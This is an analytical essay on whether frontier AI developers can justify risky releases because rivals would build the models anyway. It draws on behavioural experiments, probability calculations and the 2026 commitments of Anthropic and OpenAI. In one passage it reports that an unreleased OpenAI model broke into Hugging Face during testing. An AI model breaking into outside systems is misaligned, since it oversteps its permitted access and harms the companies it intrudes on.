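Anthropic does place a check on its own use of this argument. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high but justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with its rivals and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

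*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. It also raises the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A developer that expected Anthropic to stop at some point had reason to believe that its own restraint would help. If it now expects Anthropic to continue, it has less reason to believe this. Abandoning a promise can therefore make it truer for other developers that someone else would do it anyway.

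### Risks that add up

In the Bonn groups, one selfish choice killed all the mice and a second did no further damage. Some AI risks may work similarly. If criminals need a model's help to make a weapon, one capable and poorly guarded model may be enough, so other developers may achieve less by guarding theirs.

Other risks come from each model separately. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another developer's poor safeguards would not have made that break-in less harmful.

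Suppose two developers would each run a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. If one goes ahead, the risk is 5%. If both do, it is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The second developer adds 4.75 percentage points of risk, almost as much as if it were the only one. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway therefore hardly applies to risks of this kind, even if the rival is certain to go ahead. If OpenAI strictly applied its condition about overall risk, it could not use a rival's carelessness to justify weakening its protection against these risks.

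The remaining argument is that a developer makes its rivals' models safer by going ahead, perhaps because they follow its example or use its safety research. That may be true, but it depends on the developer's influence over its rivals and doesn't follow from the fact that they will continue.

### A rival that follows six months later

If a trader in the Amsterdam experiment held back, another could take over within seconds. Rivals usually need time to fill the gap when an AI developer holds back, so refusing is more worthwhile than it was for those traders.

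Take a harm that the first model to reach some capability would cause, so that a second model would add nothing. If the developer refuses, there is a 90% chance that a rival will build an equally dangerous model six months later and a 10% chance that nobody will. Suppose governments and researchers could use those six months to prevent a tenth of the damage. Refusing then prevents, on average,

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

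or 19% of the harm.

Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, taking part counted for 4, the harm counted for 12 and the gain was 10. The reluctance to go ahead is now 4 + 0.19 × 12 ≈ 6.3, which is less than the gain, so the developer accepts. If the harm counted for 40, the reluctance would be 11.6 and the developer should refuse, even though a rival would very probably follow.

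Much therefore depends on how useful the delay is. Anthropic's worry about losing its ability to do safety research is a reason to think a long pause by a careful developer would achieve less. A short pause need not have that effect, since a company can keep studying the models it already has. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 and had launched it by 11 September. OpenAI evidently remained competitive after that pause, but this is little evidence of how a six-month pause would affect a developer.

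### A rival that might be worse

The traders in Amsterdam replaced one another with people who did exactly the same harm. Anthropic argues that the developers who would set the pace have weaker protections, which is the stronger version of the excuse. To include this, let r be the harm from the rival's model relative to the developer's own, and d the share of that harm that six months of preparation would prevent. Refusing then prevents

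1 − 0.9 × (1 − d) × r

of the harm. The table gives the result for different assumptions. A negative number means that refusing makes the expected harm worse.

| Share of harm that the delay prevents | Rival equally dangerous | Rival 25% more dangerous | Rival twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −13% | −80% |
| 10% | 19% | −1% | −62% |
| 30% | 37% | 21% | −26% |
| 50% | 55% | 44% | 10% |

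If the delay gained by refusing is of little use, a developer that is even slightly safer than its rival has a case for going ahead. If the delay would halve the damage, refusing helps even when the rival is almost twice as dangerous. Two people who agree that a rival will follow can therefore reach opposite conclusions, because they may disagree about how much more dangerous the rival is or how much the delay would reduce the damage, and no one has measured either.

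The claim that they are safer than others gives developers a reason to go ahead, and it may persuade people who are unmoved by the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Someone who hates taking part in a harm can come to see taking part as a duty. The empty-seat excuse in Danzer and Holzmann's survey may have worked for a similar reason.

Every developer can claim to be safer than its rivals, but they can't all be right. The experiments give mixed evidence on whether people judge themselves and others fairly. Participants in Bonn and Amsterdam did not seem to exaggerate how replaceable they were, but traders in the larger Amsterdam markets overestimated how selfish others were. Developers who watch their rivals hurry could make the same mistake and set r too high.

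In the experiments, researchers could also check participants' guesses and pay them for accuracy. Nobody can yet check how dangerous a rival's next model will be, so developers can more easily believe what suits them.

### Larger stakes and a disputed harm

Participants in most of these experiments could gain about 10 euros or less, while frontier developers compete for far larger sums. If the gain and the harm in the earlier example are both multiplied by a million, they become 10 million and 12 million. The burden of taking part might also grow, but probably much less if it is mainly personal discomfort. If it rises from 4 to 4,000, it hardly affects the choice, which then depends almost entirely on whether 12 million multiplied by p exceeds 10 million.

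Large stakes therefore weaken personal scruples and make the excuse that someone else would do it anyway more important. They also make it worthwhile to refuse for a smaller chance of preventing harm. If a developer values preventing a catastrophe a thousand times as much as its profit, refusing is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it. For anyone who takes such a harm seriously, a high probability of being replaced is a weak reason to proceed, unless the replacement would be worse.

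In the laboratory, the harm was also certain, since taking the money killed the mouse or cancelled the donation. With AI, people dispute how likely a catastrophe is, which gives developers a second way to justify going ahead. The two justifications multiply, so a developer that halves its estimates of both the harm and its own influence reduces p × h to a quarter.

In Foerster and van der Weele's experiment, people whose choices were public more often understated how much good they could do, which suggests that scrutiny may encourage such doubts. OpenAI and Anthropic can less easily raise them than a company that denies the danger, because both have publicly described severe risks from their own technology. They may find it easier to argue about p than about h.

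### Who makes the decision

Most of the people who killed mice or cancelled donations in these experiments were students or members of the public. Executives differ from them in ways that could make them either more or less willing to cause harm. Schneider and colleagues found that people with fewer scruples more often take work that others consider immoral. But an AI company can also attract people who worry about AI and hope to make it safer. Executives also have obligations to investors and staff, so holding back may feel like letting colleagues down, as refusing a deal did for traders with a partner.

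A closer test would ask employees of AI developers whether they would approve a risky release. Researchers could describe the same release to everyone and randomly vary how soon a rival would follow and how careful the rival would be. If employees accepted more risk only when the rival would follow quickly, they would be responding to how much difference their refusal would make. If they accepted more risk merely because they heard that other developers had gone ahead, even though refusing would still prevent all the harm, imitation would be a better explanation.

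Boards and committees also follow different rules from the groups in Bonn, where one person who wanted the money was enough. When Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its policy requires the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the trust all to approve the risk report. Suppose each has a 70% chance of approving a risky step, independently of the others. All four approve with a probability of

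0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

That is a considerable safeguard within one company. But if one careless developer is enough to cause the harm, the industry as a whole follows the Bonn rule. With five developers that all have this procedure, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.76⁵ ≈ 0.75

The four approvers see much of the same evidence and hear the same arguments, so they would probably agree more often than this assumes, and their vetoes would offer less protection. Careful decisions inside each company can reduce the risk, but they can't change the rule that connects the companies.

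### Public scrutiny and an unsettled norm

Most participants acted anonymously, whereas journalists, regulators and former employees watch AI developers closely. This scrutiny should encourage restraint, though perhaps only a little, because in Kirchler and colleagues' experiment the threat of a fine restrained traders but exposure did not. Public criticism may therefore matter less than penalties that a developer would pay regardless of what its rivals did.

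Competition also limits what outsiders can see. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, but it means a developer can cite its rivals as a reason to continue and also as a reason to withhold some of the evidence on whether it should continue.

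The norm is also less clear. Nearly all of Bartling and colleagues' raters expected others to condemn taking money at a patient's expense, but many people, including those who build advanced AI, consider building it useful or even necessary. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while asking for limits.

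People are likely to be less reluctant to take part in an act when there is no agreed norm against it. But the Amsterdam traders cancelled donations despite a norm against doing so, and Bartling and Özdemir's only game without an agreed norm is a poor guide to AI because it had no outside victim. A clearer norm on AI might therefore help, but it probably would not be enough if developers still expected one another to ignore it.

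### Agreements on shared limits

Unlike the Amsterdam traders, companies can talk to their rivals and agree to stop together. By autumn 2026, both developers were calling for this. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. Then, on 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cites a call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI.

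In the November article, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argued shared rules would stop cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

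An agreement can undo the replacement excuse by changing what developers expect of one another. Suppose a developer and five rivals have all promised to stay below a limit, and one violation would cause the harm. If the developer thinks each rival has a 95% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all five will is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Its own restraint then very probably matters. If it trusts each rival only 80%, the probability falls to 0.33. A developer with the costs and gain in the earlier example keeps the agreement only when this probability is above 0.5, so it would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second, even though the rules and the danger are the same. One powerful developer outside the agreement could reduce the probability to almost zero, although restraint by the others might still delay the danger.

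Verification therefore catches cheats and also gives honest developers a reason to stay honest. Benistant and colleagues similarly found that people in tournaments cheated less when they knew that their rival could not cheat. But OpenAI's article did not specify who would check compliance, what would happen to a developer that broke the rules or where the first limit would be. Stephen Downes, a writer on learning and technology, judged the proposal a fancy way of having no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That seems too dismissive of the idea of thresholds, but it fairly describes an agreement that doesn't name a threshold or anyone to enforce it.

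The choice of measure matters too. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The score comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, and does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

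The last objection describes a kind of replacement inside a single company, where a developer could stop at the agreed score and then make the same model more dangerous in the second stage. In Amsterdam, limiting how much each trader could sell worked because traders had no other way to cancel donations. A limit on one part of AI training leaves developers other ways to make a model more dangerous, so they would need to combine it with measurements of what the finished models can do.

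In the same exchange, one company's small act of restraint, or at least of openness, did not leave it at a disadvantage for long. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the company's scores would help competitors but saying he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's scores. Revealing a score is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this is weak evidence about how rivals would respond to a pause. It does show that a competitor's response isn't fixed in advance, which people tend to overlook when they say "someone else will do it anyway."

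### When the argument is true

Developers can reply that their argument is correct and so isn't an excuse. If a less careful rival would soon take their place and the delay would achieve little, going ahead does less harm than stopping. The calculations above allow for this, and the experiments don't refute it.

Experiments can show what people do when they believe they are replaceable, but not whether a particular company is replaceable. Some people may have used the excuse both in the unlimited Amsterdam markets, where it was true in practice, and in the German survey, where it was false about the real payment. Even proof that a developer had adopted the argument to protect its profits would not make the argument false.

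To judge the argument, people need to know how far behind the rivals are, how safe their models are likely to be and whether they would slow down if the leader did. They also have to decide whether it is wrong to take part in a harm that would happen anyway. Behaviour can't settle that moral question, and even the Amsterdam traders' conduct did not match their judgement.

However, a developer's conduct can be evidence of whether it believes what it says. If it continues only because a rival is close behind, it should slow down when it has a clear lead. Its spending on preventing accidents with its own models should not depend on what its rivals do, and it should support binding rules that would remove its reason for racing. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead, and OpenAI says it paused in September without waiting for anyone else. But a company might also pause because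 it fears lawsuits or further break-ins, and a developer can sincerely believe that a rival is reckless and be wrong.
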